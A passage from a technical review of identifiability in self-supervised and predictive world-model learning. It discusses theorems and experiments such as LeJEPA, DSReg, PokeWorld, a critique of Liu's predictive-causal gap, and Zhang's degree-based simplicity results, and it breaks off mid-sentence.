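An entry counts as a link if it is nonzero for some range of states. Besides Structural Diversity, the theorem needs a condition that rules out cancellation. If a pixel's brightness were exactly $z_1 + z_2$, the rotated coordinate $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt 2$ would have no effect on it, so the wrong rotation would have fewer links to that pixel. To prevent this, each pixel's derivatives with respect to the latent variables that affect it must not satisfy the same linear relation in every state. Under both conditions,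 every rotation with the fewest links recovers each latent variable separately, up to order and sign.

The lamp matters because its footprint contains those of both blocks, a case that several earlier theorems based on sparse structure exclude. Zheng and colleagues prove that their condition is strictly weaker than the ones those theorems require.

It may still be too strong for raw pixels. A variable's footprint includes every pixel it affects in any state. If both blocks can travel over the whole table, each may affect every pixel at some point, so their footprints coincide even though the blocks never overlap in a single image. Zheng and colleagues suggest that identical footprints might not occur in the real world, but objects moving in a shared space seem like an obvious way to produce them. The method allows fixed preprocessing of the images, so choosing different observed variables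 could help.

$D$ is unknown in practice, so DSReg estimates it. Around each of a set of sample points, DSReg fits a linear regression that predicts the observations from the representation. It then searches for the rotation that gives the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. It uses this sum instead of the count because the sum is easier to minimise. DSReg keeps the encoder frozen and does not train a global decoder.

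On a Gaussian version of 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes, the rotation raised the MCC from 0.640 to 0.921 over twenty runs. In a synthetic test with eight latent variables, a full linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.988 both before and after the rotation. But when each variable was read from a single coordinate using only eight labelled examples, the rotation improved predictions from worse than guessing the average to nearly as good as the full probe's. Standard methods that use only the representation, such as linear ICA, left the variables mixed.

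The failures also fit the theory. When the researchers gave two variables identical footprints, DSReg recovered the plane they span but could not separate them. In a test that started from exact rotations of the state, the MCC declined slowly from 0.85 with 128 variables to about 0.82 with 2,048, where an unrotated mixture would score about 0.09.

DSReg requires every assumption of the LeJEPA theorem, plus its own. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, the encoder recovered the state only partly, which limited what the rotation could achieve. All the benchmarks are simulated or rendered, and the method has not yet been tried on a physical robot.

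### Masked reconstruction and diffusion

Masked reconstruction has targets made of pixels or tokens, not representations. For masked text, the softmax theorem of Roeder and colleagues already applies.

A similar argument works for images. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average of the hidden part given the visible part, $\mathbb{E}[x_M \mid x_V]$. If the last step is linear, two perfect models satisfy

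$$W f(x_V) = \tilde W \tilde f(x_V)$$

for every visible part. When the columns of each matrix are linearly independent, $f$ and $\tilde f$ are linear functions of each other. This covers only the last layer, whereas users of masked image models usually keep an earlier one and discard the decoder above it.

Agreement between models again does not imply agreement with the world. Suppose the current frame reveals $z$, the hidden part is a pixel of the next frame with brightness $z'^3$, and the state follows the Gaussian rule with $\rho = 0.9$. The best prediction is

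$$\mathbb{E}[z'^3 \mid z] = 0.729\,z^3 + 0.513\,z .$$

A one-dimensional last layer must store this curve rather than $z$, and a different camera would produce a different curve. LeJEPA avoids this dependence on the camera because it compares two representations, and an encoder that can undo $g$ removes the camera's effect.

The diffusion loss has a unique best output as well. If $p_t$ is the distribution of the data after adding noise at level $t$, the best estimate of the noise is

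$$\epsilon^*(x_t, t) = -\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \nabla \log p_t(x_t).$$

The objective's optimum depends only on the distribution of the observations. For single images, all models related by a map $T$ therefore share this optimum, and the impossibility results apply in full.

A video diffusion model that perfectly matches pairs of frames from the Gaussian world contains enough information to identify the state, since one could generate pairs from it and train LeJEPA on them. But the diffusion loss does not require any layer of the network to represent the state linearly. The data and assumptions can therefore determine the latent variables even when the objective does not determine where the network represents them.

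In a 2025 position paper, Reizinger and colleagues argued that self-supervised learning needs an identifiability theory grounded in experiments. Such a theory would have to explain two results from LeJEPA's training runs. In two dimensions, giving SIGReg half the weight of the loss reduced $R^2$ to about 0, while a weight below 0.0001 was too weak to identify the state. In the larger simulations, recovery rose slowly for hundreds or thousands of steps and then jumped to its final value. The theorems describe only the optimum with unlimited data, so they don't predict which weights work or when the jump happens.

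## Which parts of the world does a predictive objective leave out?

An encoder with too few outputs discards part of the state, as the LeJEPA simulations showed. An encoder with enough outputs can still lose a variable if the sensors do not reveal it, or if the quantities the encoder has to predict do not depend on it.

### Absent and entangled variables

A variable is absent from a representation if the representation contains no information about it. It is entangled if the representation determines it but mixes it with other variables. The spiral, for example, entangles the positions of the two blocks. A trained decoder can recover both positions from the spiral, but no decoder can recover an absent variable.

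Whether a variable counts as absent also depends on precision. A single number can store both block positions by alternating their digits, so that 0.50 and 0.92 become 0.5902. But adding 0.01 gives 0.6002, which changes the blue block's stored position from 0.92 to 0.02. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) rules out such codes by counting a variable as represented only if some function recovers its exact value from the representation and small changes to the representation rarely change that function's output by much.

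A low score on a linear probe doesn't show whether a variable is absent or entangled.

### Receiving touch and predicting touch

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how training affects which physical quantities a probe can recover. In its simulation, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object's mass, drag (how quickly it slows when gliding) and contact stiffness (how hard it pushes back when the finger presses into it) change between episodes, but its appearance does not. The sensors provide small greyscale images, the finger's position and velocity, and the contact force.

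The researchers trained six joint-embedding models on the same 4,000 episodes, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Every model received images and actions and had to predict the representations of frames 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. The models differed only in which other sensor readings they received and which they had to predict. A linear probe then estimated the physical parameters from the frozen model after 16 steps that included contact. The table gives the average $R^2$ over three training runs.

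| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
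| Reference: network trained to estimate the parameters from all sensors | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The model that received touch as input but did not predict it scored about zero on stiffness, while the model that predicted touch from images alone scored 0.43. Stiffness affects the peak contact force but barely affects where the object goes, so it does little to help predict future images. Under squared error, a parameter helps reduce the loss only if it changes the average outcome that the model should predict. The encoder also produces the representations that the model must predict, so it can leave out touch readings that are hard to predict.

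Tan and colleagues also varied the weight of contact frames in the touch loss. As they reduced it from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the $R^2$ for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. Each setting had only one training run, but the trend is clear.

The world model's score of 0.43 is surprising because a reference network that estimated stiffness from the actions and the object's path in the images scored −0.03. The world model also received only images and actions, so these must contain information that the reference network missed. The reference scores are therefore not upper limits, as the researchers acknowledge.

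Like the linear probe, the nonlinear probe scored zero on stiffness for the model that received only touch. But it also scored zero on mass for the same model, where the linear probe had reached 0.21. The nonlinear probe evidently missed some information, so its failure on stiffness does not prove that stiffness is absent from the model.

### How far ahead the model predicts

An object moving at 0.3 units per second travels 0.015 units in one step of the simulation and, if nothing slows it, 0.24 units in sixteen steps. Its velocity therefore matters much more for predicting the frame sixteen steps ahead than for predicting the next one.

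Tan and colleagues compared image-only models that predicted one step ahead with models that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead. With a strong regulariser, the longer horizons raised the $R^2$ for position from 0.05 to 0.90 and for velocity from 0.11 to 0.35. With a weaker regulariser, position rose from 0.85 to 0.99 and velocity from 0.30 to 0.64. Three separate one-step predictions with the same total loss weight as the three horizons reached only 0.39 for velocity, so the extra weight on prediction does not fully explain the gain from longer horizons. But for position, weakening the regulariser helped almost as much as predicting further ahead.

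Longer horizons can also make a predictive objective more likely to leave out variables that change randomly, because they become harder to predict. In the Gaussian world of the LeJEPA theorem, a variable with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring frames still has a correlation of 0.85 after sixteen steps, but for a variable that starts at 0.95, the correlation falls to 0.44.

### Forecasts that depend on drag

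Drag is visible only while an object glides. The reference network recovered drag from these glides with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The linear probe on the model with all inputs and targets reached only 0.13 on glides and 0.12 during contact, although the paper describes the readout on glides as far better.

Yet the same model's forecasts depended on drag almost exactly as they should. Tan and colleagues divided how much the predicted distance changed with drag by how much the true distance changed. The ratio was 1.04, where 1 is correct and 0 means drag has no effect on the forecast.

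Entanglement could explain the difference. An object with initial speed $v$ and drag $\gamma$ glides a distance of

$$\frac{v\,(1 - e^{-\gamma t})}{\gamma}$$

in time $t$. If the representation stores the speed and the expected distance, together they determine drag, but only through a nonlinear formula. A nonlinear probe on glides would test this explanation, but the published nonlinear results cover only windows with contact.

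The forecasts barely depended on drag when the finger had just released the object (the ratio was close to zero), probably because the model had seen little or no gliding from which to infer it.

Making a parameter easier for a probe to read also doesn't guarantee that the forecasts use it correctly. When one variant was trained with extra targets that revealed the parameters, the probe read drag on glides with an $R^2$ of 0.82, but the predicted distance increased with drag instead of decreasing. Among models that also received the object's position and velocity, adding these targets raised the $R^2$ for mass from 0.10 to 0.48. But the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only 0.23 times as strongly as in the simulator, and the error in that effect did not fall.

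### Force readings from real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on RH20T, a dataset of real robot manipulation with cameras and force sensors at the wrist. They trained the models on 2,947 episodes from one robot and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data.

| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | $R^2$, current force | $R^2$, force 0.4 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.28 | −0.15 |
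| Images | Pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Images, pose, force | None | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Images, pose, force | Pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Images, pose, force (untrained network) | None | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The third and last rows show that training can remove information. The untrained network preserves the force reading almost intact, but the probe can no longer recover it once the network has been trained without a force target. The probe can still recover the position of the robot's hand from that trained network, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Adding force as a training target preserves the current reading and slightly improves the forecast of future force.

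The results only partly match the simulation. In PokeWorld, predicting touch from images was enough to make stiffness readable, but here predicting force from images failed. The model may need force as an input as well as a prediction target, because small greyscale images reveal little about how hard a gripper is pressing.

### Does prediction favour the environment?

In a single-author preprint, Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that predictive training systematically picks the wrong variables. Liu divides the state $x = (s, e)$ into a system $s$, which the user cares about, and an environment $e$, which is everything else. The state follows a linear rule with Gaussian noise, $x_{t+1} = A x_t + \xi_t$. The encoder compresses it into one number, $y_t = w^\top x_t$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1, and has to predict the next value of this number from the current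 one. With the best linear predictor, the loss is

$$R(w) = \mathrm{Var}(y)\,(1 - r^2),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $y_t$ and $y_{t+1}$.

The theorem states that for some stable choices of $A$ and the noise, every minimiser $w$ gives more weight to $e$ than to $s$, so the system-only encoder, which stores $s$ alone, is not optimal. Liu concludes that extra capacity, meaning a wider choice of functions that each still have a single output, cannot make the system-only encoder optimal, because a wider choice cannot raise the minimum loss.

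The proof uses this example, in which the environment changes slowly and drives the system:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.05\,s_t - 0.90\,e_t + \text{noise}, \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.98\,e_t + \text{noise},$$

with noise variances of 0.05 and 0.10. The best encoder points 43.7 degrees away from the system axis and has a loss of 0.074, compared with 0.174 for $s$ alone. But at that angle the weight on $s$ is 0.72 and the weight on $e$ is 0.69, so the example contradicts the claim that $e$ gets more weight. The formal version of the theorem in the supplement omits this claim. It does hold in simpler cases, for example when the two variables do not interact and the system has the noisier updates.

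A bigger problem is that an encoder can reduce the loss either by raising the correlation $r$ or by lowering the variance of $y$. In the optimal direction the variance is 0.074, the same as the loss to three decimals. The correlation is only 0.04, so prediction removes about 0.2% of the variance. This direction has the lowest loss because $s$ and $e$ nearly cancel in the weighted sum, leaving little variance to predict. The supplement notes that this is the direction of least variance, but interprets this as compression reinforcing the bias towards the environment. LeJEPA and VICReg have regularisers that stop the encoder from reducing the loss by shrinking the variance of its outputs.

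The table below repeats the example with the variance of $y$ fixed at one. The calculation uses the same matrices but is not Liu's. The last column gives the share of the variance of $s$ that a linear probe could recover from $y$.

| Encoder direction | Variance of $y$ | Correlation $r$ | Loss with unit weights | Loss with unit variance | $R^2$ for $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.31 | 0.96 | 0.174 | 0.075 | 1.00 |
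| Environment only | 2.53 | 0.98 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.94 |
| 43.7°, the published optimum | 0.074 | 0.04 | 0.074 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| −61.5°, the optimum with unit variance | 4.44 | 0.99 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.97 |

With the variance fixed, the environment still has a lower loss than the system, and the best direction gives the environment more weight (0.88 against 0.48), so this part of the argument holds. But the best encoder hardly leaves the system out, because the environment drives the system so strongly that a probe could recover 97% of the system's variance from the encoder's output.

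Variables that do not interact provide a better example. If we set the coupling of −0.90 to zero, the unit-weight loss of each variable equals its noise variance. The system then has the lower loss, 0.05 against 0.10 for the environment, which is the opposite of what Liu argues. With unit variance, the losses are about 0.998 for the system and 0.040 for the environment, so the best encoder stores the environment and no information about the system. The basic claim is therefore right for this case, but the published loss does not show it.

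### The neural network experiments

Liu also trained small neural encoders with one output on 539 versions of the two-variable world, with five random seeds each, for 2,695 runs in total. Causal fidelity, the share of the encoder's sensitivity that goes to the system, is

$$\frac{|\partial y/\partial s|}{|\partial y/\partial s| + |\partial y/\partial e|}.$$

It averaged 0.49, and only 2.5% of runs exceeded 0.70.

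The paper describes no constraint on the scale of the network's output, so the network could reduce its loss by shrinking every output towards zero. The average loss was 99.3% below that of the best linear encoder, as one would expect if the outputs had shrunk. In the worked example, by comparison, no encoder with unit variance, however flexible, could have a loss below about 0.014, roughly half the best linear value of 0.026. Random weights would also give a fidelity near one half on average, since they treat the two inputs alike. The runs therefore provide little evidence that training favours the environment.

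A separate calculation with up to 100 environment variables gave a fidelity of about $10^{-8}$, but it used the same unit-weight loss. Its reported gaps between the system-only loss and the optimum, 0.60 to 1.17 on average, are also hard to reconcile with the described set-up, where the system's variance stays below 0.5 and the loss cannot exceed that variance.

The last experiment used a nonlinear Duffing oscillator driven by a randomly changing environment. Recurrent networks with 32 hidden units received both variables as input. One group had to predict both, and the other only the oscillator. Liu called a network environment-dominant if its strongest single-unit correlation was with the environment rather than the oscillator. Of the networks that predicted both variables, 28 of 51 (55%) were environment-dominant, compared with 12 of 49 (24%) that predicted only the oscillator.

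But the two correlations were almost equal, with a ratio mostly between 0.99 and 1.05. The supplement reports that only one of the 51 networks and none of the 49 are environment-dominant if the ratio must exceed 1.05. Most of these networks seem to have kept both variables, which is unsurprising because they had 32 units to store two numbers.

Liu puts more weight on a test in which the environment's behaviour changed after training. The median prediction error rose by a factor of 1.82 for networks that predicted both variables, and stayed the same for the others. But the change doubled the standard deviation of the environment's noise. The noise variances of the oscillator and environment are in the ratio 0.09 to 0.04 before the change and 0.09 to 0.16 after it. Even a perfect predictor's total error would therefore rise by a factor of $0.25/0.13 = 1.92$, so the test doesn't show that the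 networks had learned a worse representation.

When the representation is too small to hold everything, a predictive loss does not inherently favour the variables that a user cares about.

### Variables that help to predict others

It would also be too simple to say that the encoder ranks variables by how predictable each one is. Levy and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whole sets of variables. They assume that the regulariser fixes the distribution of the representation, which limits how much information it can hold, and that prediction errors are Gaussian. Under these assumptions, an ideally trained encoder keeps the set $S$ that maximises

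$$I(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ is the set's current values and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A traffic light that changes at random can't be predicted, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. An encoder that retains information about the cyclist may therefore also retain the light's colour. To test this, Levy and colleagues trained models on pairs of photographs beside a small coloured patch that acted as the light. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability $q$, the light's colour determined which photograph was replaced, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always random.

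If a representation includes both photographs, the light adds 0 bits of information about the next frame at $q = 0$, roughly 0.19 bits at $q = 0.5$ and 1 bit at $q = 1$. In models with only three output dimensions, a probe recovered the light's colour more accurately as $q$ rose.

Variables can also displace one another without interacting. In a second experiment, two pairs of photographs had to share the same three dimensions. When one pair became more predictable, the model represented it better and the other pair worse, though the other pair had not changed. These small synthetic tests show the direction of each effect, but not how large it would be in a model trained on natural video.

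The theory agrees with earlier results in which useful variables disappeared from a model's representation. Levy and colleagues cite a model of the video game Pong that represented the slowly changing score but suppressed the ball. They also cite an experiment in which a random visual cue determined which action would earn a reward, yet a probe could barely recover the cue. The training objective did not include the reward, and the cue did not help predict anything else in the scene.

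### Would a larger representation keep everything?

In the two-variable world above, a linear encoder with two uncorrelated outputs of unit variance would have to keep both variables. Extra outputs guarantee less when the encoder is nonlinear. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested encoders with 512 outputs on videos of just three dots. One dot stayed still within each video, one moved according to recorded actions that the model received, and one moved unpredictably. The table gives the error of a linear probe for the dots' positions in a square with sides of length 1.

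| Training objective | Stationary dot | Controlled dot | Random dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint embedding with VICReg | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| Predicting the action from two frames | 0.272 | 0.035 | 0.298 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

The VICReg model located the stationary dot but did little better than guessing for the controlled one, even though the actions made its motion predictable. A possible reason is that any function of the stationary dot's position is also perfectly predictable, so the encoder can fill all 512 outputs with different, uncorrelated functions of that position and have no prediction error. An encoder that stored both dots could do equally well, so the loss does not favor either encoder. Training with reconstruction kept both dots because both appear in the pixels the model has to reproduce.

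SIGReg can leave the same gap. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a "lazy encoder" whose representations vary enough to satisfy SIGReg but contain only the minimum physical information needed to reduce the prediction loss. To address this, the paper adds a training target based on physical quantities. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) similarly adds targets from a robot's recorded state.

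Prediction can work without such targets when the scene contains little else to predict. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of a real pendulum, maximising the information shared between past and future while penalising complexity. The model recovered a two-dimensional representation whose coordinates aligned smoothly with the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Video from a car's dashboard is a harder case, and the researchers who ran the dot experiments suggest that a model trained on it might represent the slowly drifting clouds and miss how the traffic behaves.

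## Can a preference for simple functions pick out the true variables?

When several solutions have the same loss, as in the dot experiments, the network's inductive bias decides which one training finds. Zhang and colleagues study one such bias, a preference for simple functions, and prove that a learner with a strict form of it can recover the true latent variables even when its tasks are complicated functions of them. The proof needs a definition of simplicity, but the result depends mostly on an assumption about which tasks the learner trains on.

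### Measuring simplicity by degree

No generally accepted measure of complexity for continuous functions is easy to analyse. Computers store everything as bits, so Zhang and colleagues instead let the state consist of $d$ bits and the observation of $m$ bits, each either $+1$ or $-1$. In the table example, let $z_1$ be $+1$ if the red block is in the left half and $-1$ if it is in the right half, and define $z_2$ the same way for the blue block. The product $z_1 z_2$ is then $+1$ when the blocks are in the same half and $-1$ otherwise.

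Every function of such bits equals exactly one weighted sum of products of different bits, known as its Fourier–Walsh expansion. For example, the function that is $+1$ when at least one block is on the left is

$$\max(z_1, z_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 - \tfrac12 z_1 z_2 .$$

The degree of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, which is 2 here.

Now suppose a network has to solve $n$ tasks. It can compute each answer directly from the observation. Or it can use an encoder $f$ with $d$ outputs and, for each task, a head $c_i$ that computes the answer from the representation. The cost of the second design is

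$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \deg(f_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \deg(c_i).$$

Among all models that solve every task perfectly, the learner in the theorems picks one with the lowest cost.

### One task and many tasks

With a single task, the degree of the direct solution is never more than the sum of the degrees of an encoder and its head. Substituting the encoder's polynomials into the head gives a direct solution, a polynomial in the observed bits whose degree is at most the sum of the encoder's degrees alone. For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both visible in an image and the task is to report $z_1 z_2$, the direct solution has degree 2. An encoder that outputs $(z_1, z_1 z_2)$ has degrees that sum to 3, and its head adds another 1.

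This changes with many tasks, because the heads share one encoder. An encoder has $d$ outputs of degree at most $d$, so its total degree is at most $d^2$. If using the representation lowers the total degree of the heads by more than $d^2$, then sharing it gives a lower total degree overall, even counting the encoder. With ten bits and a reduction of one degree per task, 101 tasks are enough. With a thousand bits, the same calculation gives just over a million tasks, though fewer may be enough if the encoder is simple or the reductions are larger.

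Zhang and colleagues connect the theorem to pretraining by treating next-token prediction and contrastive learning as large collections of prediction tasks. They also use the theorem to compare objectives. A network that has to reconstruct its whole input can copy each bit with a degree-1 function, so learning a representation doesn't make the task any simpler. Predicting masked parts of an image directly is harder, and knowing what the image shows could make it much simpler.

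### The two-bit case

Sharing a representation makes it worthwhile to have one, but does not determine which one. An alternative to the true variables $(z_1, z_2)$ is $(w_1, w_2) = (z_1, z_1 z_2)$, which stores which half the red block is in and whether the blue block is in the same half. Both representations determine the state, since $z_2 = w_1 w_2$. The table gives the degree of a head that outputs each quantity.

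| Quantity | Degree on $(z_1, z_2)$ | Degree on $(w_1, w_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the red block, $z_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Half with the blue block, $z_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| Same half or not, $z_1 z_2$ | 2 | 1 |

The alternative makes one question harder and another easier, so the totals are equal. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version, their representational no-free-lunch theorem. If tasks are drawn uniformly from all functions of the state, the average degree per task tends to the same value for every representation that determines the state. Switching between such representations only permutes the set of all functions, so it cannot change their average degree.

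The main theorem breaks the tie by assuming a task distribution that gives extra weight to simple tasks. To generate each task, one draws a limit $k$ between 1 and $d$, where every limit has a positive probability $p_k$, and then draws a function uniformly from those whose degree in the true variables is at most $k$. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the encoder that makes the tasks simplest overall recovers every true bit, up to order and sign. This is componentwise identifiability, since the only possible rescaling of a bit is a change of sign.

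In the two-bit case, a typical task with limit 1 has the form

$$a + b z_1 + c z_2 = a + b w_1 + c\, w_1 w_2 ,$$

which costs 1 on the true variables and 2 on the alternative. A typical task with limit 2 is

$$a + b z_1 + c z_2 + e z_1 z_2 = a + b w_1 + c\, w_1 w_2 + e w_2 ,$$

which costs 2 on both. If a share $p_1$ of the tasks has limit 1, the average head costs $2 - p_1$ on the true variables and 2 on the alternative. Any positive $p_1$ is therefore enough in the long run.

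The number of tasks this takes depends on $p_1$ and on the generating function. Suppose the observation is $x = (z_1, z_1 z_2)$. Solving the tasks directly from $x$ has a total complexity of $2n$. An encoder that recovers the true variables outputs $x_1$ and $x_1 x_2$, so its complexity is 3, and its heads add about $(2 - p_1)n$. The encoder and heads together are simpler than the direct solution once $p_1 n > 3$, which means more than 30 tasks at $p_1 = 0.1$ and more than 300 at $p_1 = 0.01$.

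The roles of the two sets of variables reverse if the blocks and images stay the same but the simple tasks have the form $a + b w_1 + c w_2$. These tasks have complexity 1 in $(w_1, w_2)$ and 2 in $(z_1, z_2)$, so the same learner now stores whether the blocks are in the same half and has to compute where the blue one is. The theorem's "true" variables are therefore those in which the training tasks tend to be simple, whether or not they cause the images.

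The theorem is therefore useful to the extent that people's tasks are simple in the variables they care about. In a later post, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, Zhang argues that they are, because most tasks that interest people concern meaning, and because language has to be coherent and abstracts away from detail. This is plausible for text but less clear for video, where much of the loss depends on exact pixel values. The post itself gives the example of predicting the colour of an image's central pixel, which a semantic representation may not make easier. It recommends predicting representations instead of pixels or tokens, and adding simple tasks such as inferring velocity and acceleration.

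### How much the theorem assumes

A task with limit 1 is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant, so the training targets come close to being labels for those variables, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Given $d$ such tasks with linearly independent weights, one could solve for the state using linear algebra. The learner in the theorem has a harder problem only because it does not know which of its tasks have limit 1.

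Zhang and colleagues conjecture that these tasks are often unnecessary, but they give a case in which they are needed. Add a green block with bit $z_3$, and consider the representation

$$(z_1,\; z_1 z_2,\; z_1 z_3),$$

which stores the red block's half and whether each of the other two blocks is in that half. Every function of degree at most 2 in the true variables also has degree at most 2 in these. For example, whether the blue and green blocks are in the same half is the product of the second and third coordinates, because $z_1^2 = 1$. With three bits, every function has degree at most 3 anyway, so without tasks of limit 1 the two representations tie.

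They expect such cases to be rare with more variables, and the calculation partly supports this for this representation. With four blocks, the question $z_2 z_3 z_4$ has degree 3 in the true variables and degree 4 in the alternative, so tasks with limit 3 break the tie. But if every task has limit 2, the tie persists for any number of blocks, and the learner could not determine whether to store positions or comparisons with the red block.

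The result also depends on the restriction to bits. Zhang and colleagues say this restriction involves no loss of generality, but *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026), a later work on identifiability, lists it among the result's assumptions. A 45-degree rotation of two bits produces values such as $\sqrt 2$ and 0, which the encoder is not allowed to output, so the set-up rules out such rotations even without a preference for simplicity. If the representation could contain any real numbers, an invertible linear mixture of the variables would leave the degree of every polynomial unchanged, so a preference for low degree could recover the variables only up to a linear map.

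A position can also be written in bits in more than one way. If we divide the table into eight strips and number them in ordinary binary, the strip number is a weighted sum of three bits, so reporting it has degree 1. But moving from strip 3 (011) to strip 4 (100) changes all three bits. Engineers often prefer a Gray code, which stores the same position but changes only one bit between neighbouring strips. Getting the ordinary bits back from a Gray code means multiplying up to three of its bits together, so reporting the strip number has degree 3. With sixteen bits per position, it would have degree 16.

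The theorem applies to a learner that finds the exact minimum, and a high-degree term raises the degree even if its coefficient is tiny. The function $z_1 + 0.000001\, z_1 z_2 \cdots z_{10}$ is almost indistinguishable from $z_1$, yet it has degree 10 instead of 1. Gradient descent changes such coefficients gradually, and nothing drives them to exactly zero. Klindt and colleagues bound the error of an encoder that only approximately minimises the LeJEPA loss, but there is no comparable bound for this theorem.

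Zhang and colleagues tested whether gradient descent behaves roughly as the theorem predicts. They generated ten observed bits, each a product of up to five of ten latent bits, and trained networks on 1, 4, 8 or 64 tasks at once. Each task was a random product of latent bits, with a limit of two, three or four bits per product. Under all three limits, a linear probe recovered the latent bits with a much smaller error after training on 64 tasks than after training on one.

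Some of these tasks consisted of a single latent bit. If all products were equally likely, about 11 of the 64 tasks would have been single bits when products were limited to two bits, but fewer than two would have been when the limit was four. The result for products of up to four bits is therefore the most informative, since training revealed few of the latent variables directly in that case.

### Architectures with a different notion of simplicity

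A single bit is simpler than a product when measured by degree, but a network's architecture might make some products easier to compute than single bits. Zhang and colleagues call an architecture compatible if its measure of complexity agrees with degree, and they prove that the main theorem still holds for any compatible architecture.

Without compatibility, a preference for simple functions can fail to pick out the true variables, even with two bits. Suppose an architecture assigns complexity 1 to the product of its two inputs but complexity 2 to the second input alone. A head for $a + b z_1 + c z_2$ then has complexity 2 in the true variables. In the alternative variables $w_1$ and $w_2$, the same task is $a + b w_1 + c\, w_1 w_2$, which has complexity 1. The learner therefore chooses the alternative, even though the tasks are simple in the true variables by the usual measure. In general,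 for any $k$ up to $d$, there is an incompatible architecture for which computing some true variable from the learned ones requires a function of degree at least $k$.

The activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit in a network applies to its input, seems to matter most in practice. The ten-bit experiments all used squaring, $\sigma(x) = x^2$, because it makes products easy to build. In preliminary runs, both the preference for low degree and the recovery of the latent bits were very sensitive to this choice. The usual activation, ReLU, passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReLU networks did not show a pure low-degree bias.

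They then tested whether a more compatible architecture extrapolates better, starting with polynomials of one variable. For each degree from 1 to 3, they drew 50 polynomials and trained a four-layer network on 50,000 points between $-1$ and 1, then tested it between $-2$ and 2. A ReLU network's function is made of straight pieces, so far enough from the training data it continues in a straight line. If a network fit $x^2$ perfectly up to $x = 1$ and then continued at the same slope, it would reach 3 at $x = 2$, where the correct value is 4. For $x^3$, it would reach 4 instead of 8.

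In the modified network, a quarter of the units squared their input, a quarter passed it on unchanged, and the rest were still ReLUs. This network could have fit the training range equally well using only its ReLUs, but it extrapolated much better than the original on polynomials of degree 2 and 3. Apparently training favoured the units that made the function simple, though the designer still had to include units that squared their input.

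The second test used simulations of either a ball falling under gravity with some horizontal speed or two balls colliding elastically. The researchers trained a small transformer, with four layers of width 512, on a million sequences of 32 frames to predict the last 29 frames from the first three. The test balls were larger and faster than any in training, with starting speeds of 4.5 to 6 instead of at most 4. Averaged over five runs, replacing the activations reduced the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.07 for falling balls and from 0.29 to 0.13 for collisions. Both versions had almost no error on the training data.

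The new units especially suit the falling ball. When the time steps are equal, the ball's next height is a linear function of its last two heights, so units that pass their input on unchanged can compute it exactly. Collisions are a fairer test because the speeds afterwards depend on a ratio of the masses, which no combination of squares and sums reproduces exactly. But the transformer received each ball's radius and coordinates as numbers, so it had to infer only the velocities from the physical state. The experiment shows that compatible activations help a network extrapolate a physical law, but it does not test whether they help an encoder recover latent variables from images. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

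### Shorter descriptions

Degree is one measure of simplicity among many, and a more general one might depend less on such choices. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. The minimum description length principle uses the same idea to choose between models. For data $D$, it selects the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

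where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $L(D \mid M)$ the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. A model that fits better shortens the second part but may lengthen the first.

In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li argue that compressing data is almost always the best strategy, both for identifying hypotheses and for prediction. They prove that an ideal form of the minimum description length principle agrees with Bayesian reasoning from a universal prior if the data look like a typical random sample from the chosen hypothesis. No general method can compute the length of the shortest description, so in practice people have to approximate it.

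Description length can provide evidence for a hidden variable. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, give an example in which two observed strings are noisy copies of the same random string of $n$ bits, with independent noise. Describing the distribution of each observed string separately requires writing out the random string twice, in about $2n$ bits. A model with a hidden common cause needs only one copy, in about $n$ bits. They treat the saving as a hint that the hidden cause is real. The saving arises in the same way as in the multi-task theorem, where many heads share one encoder.

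They also proposed that a similar comparison can reveal the direction of a cause. As *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) states the rule, if $X$ causes $Y$, then

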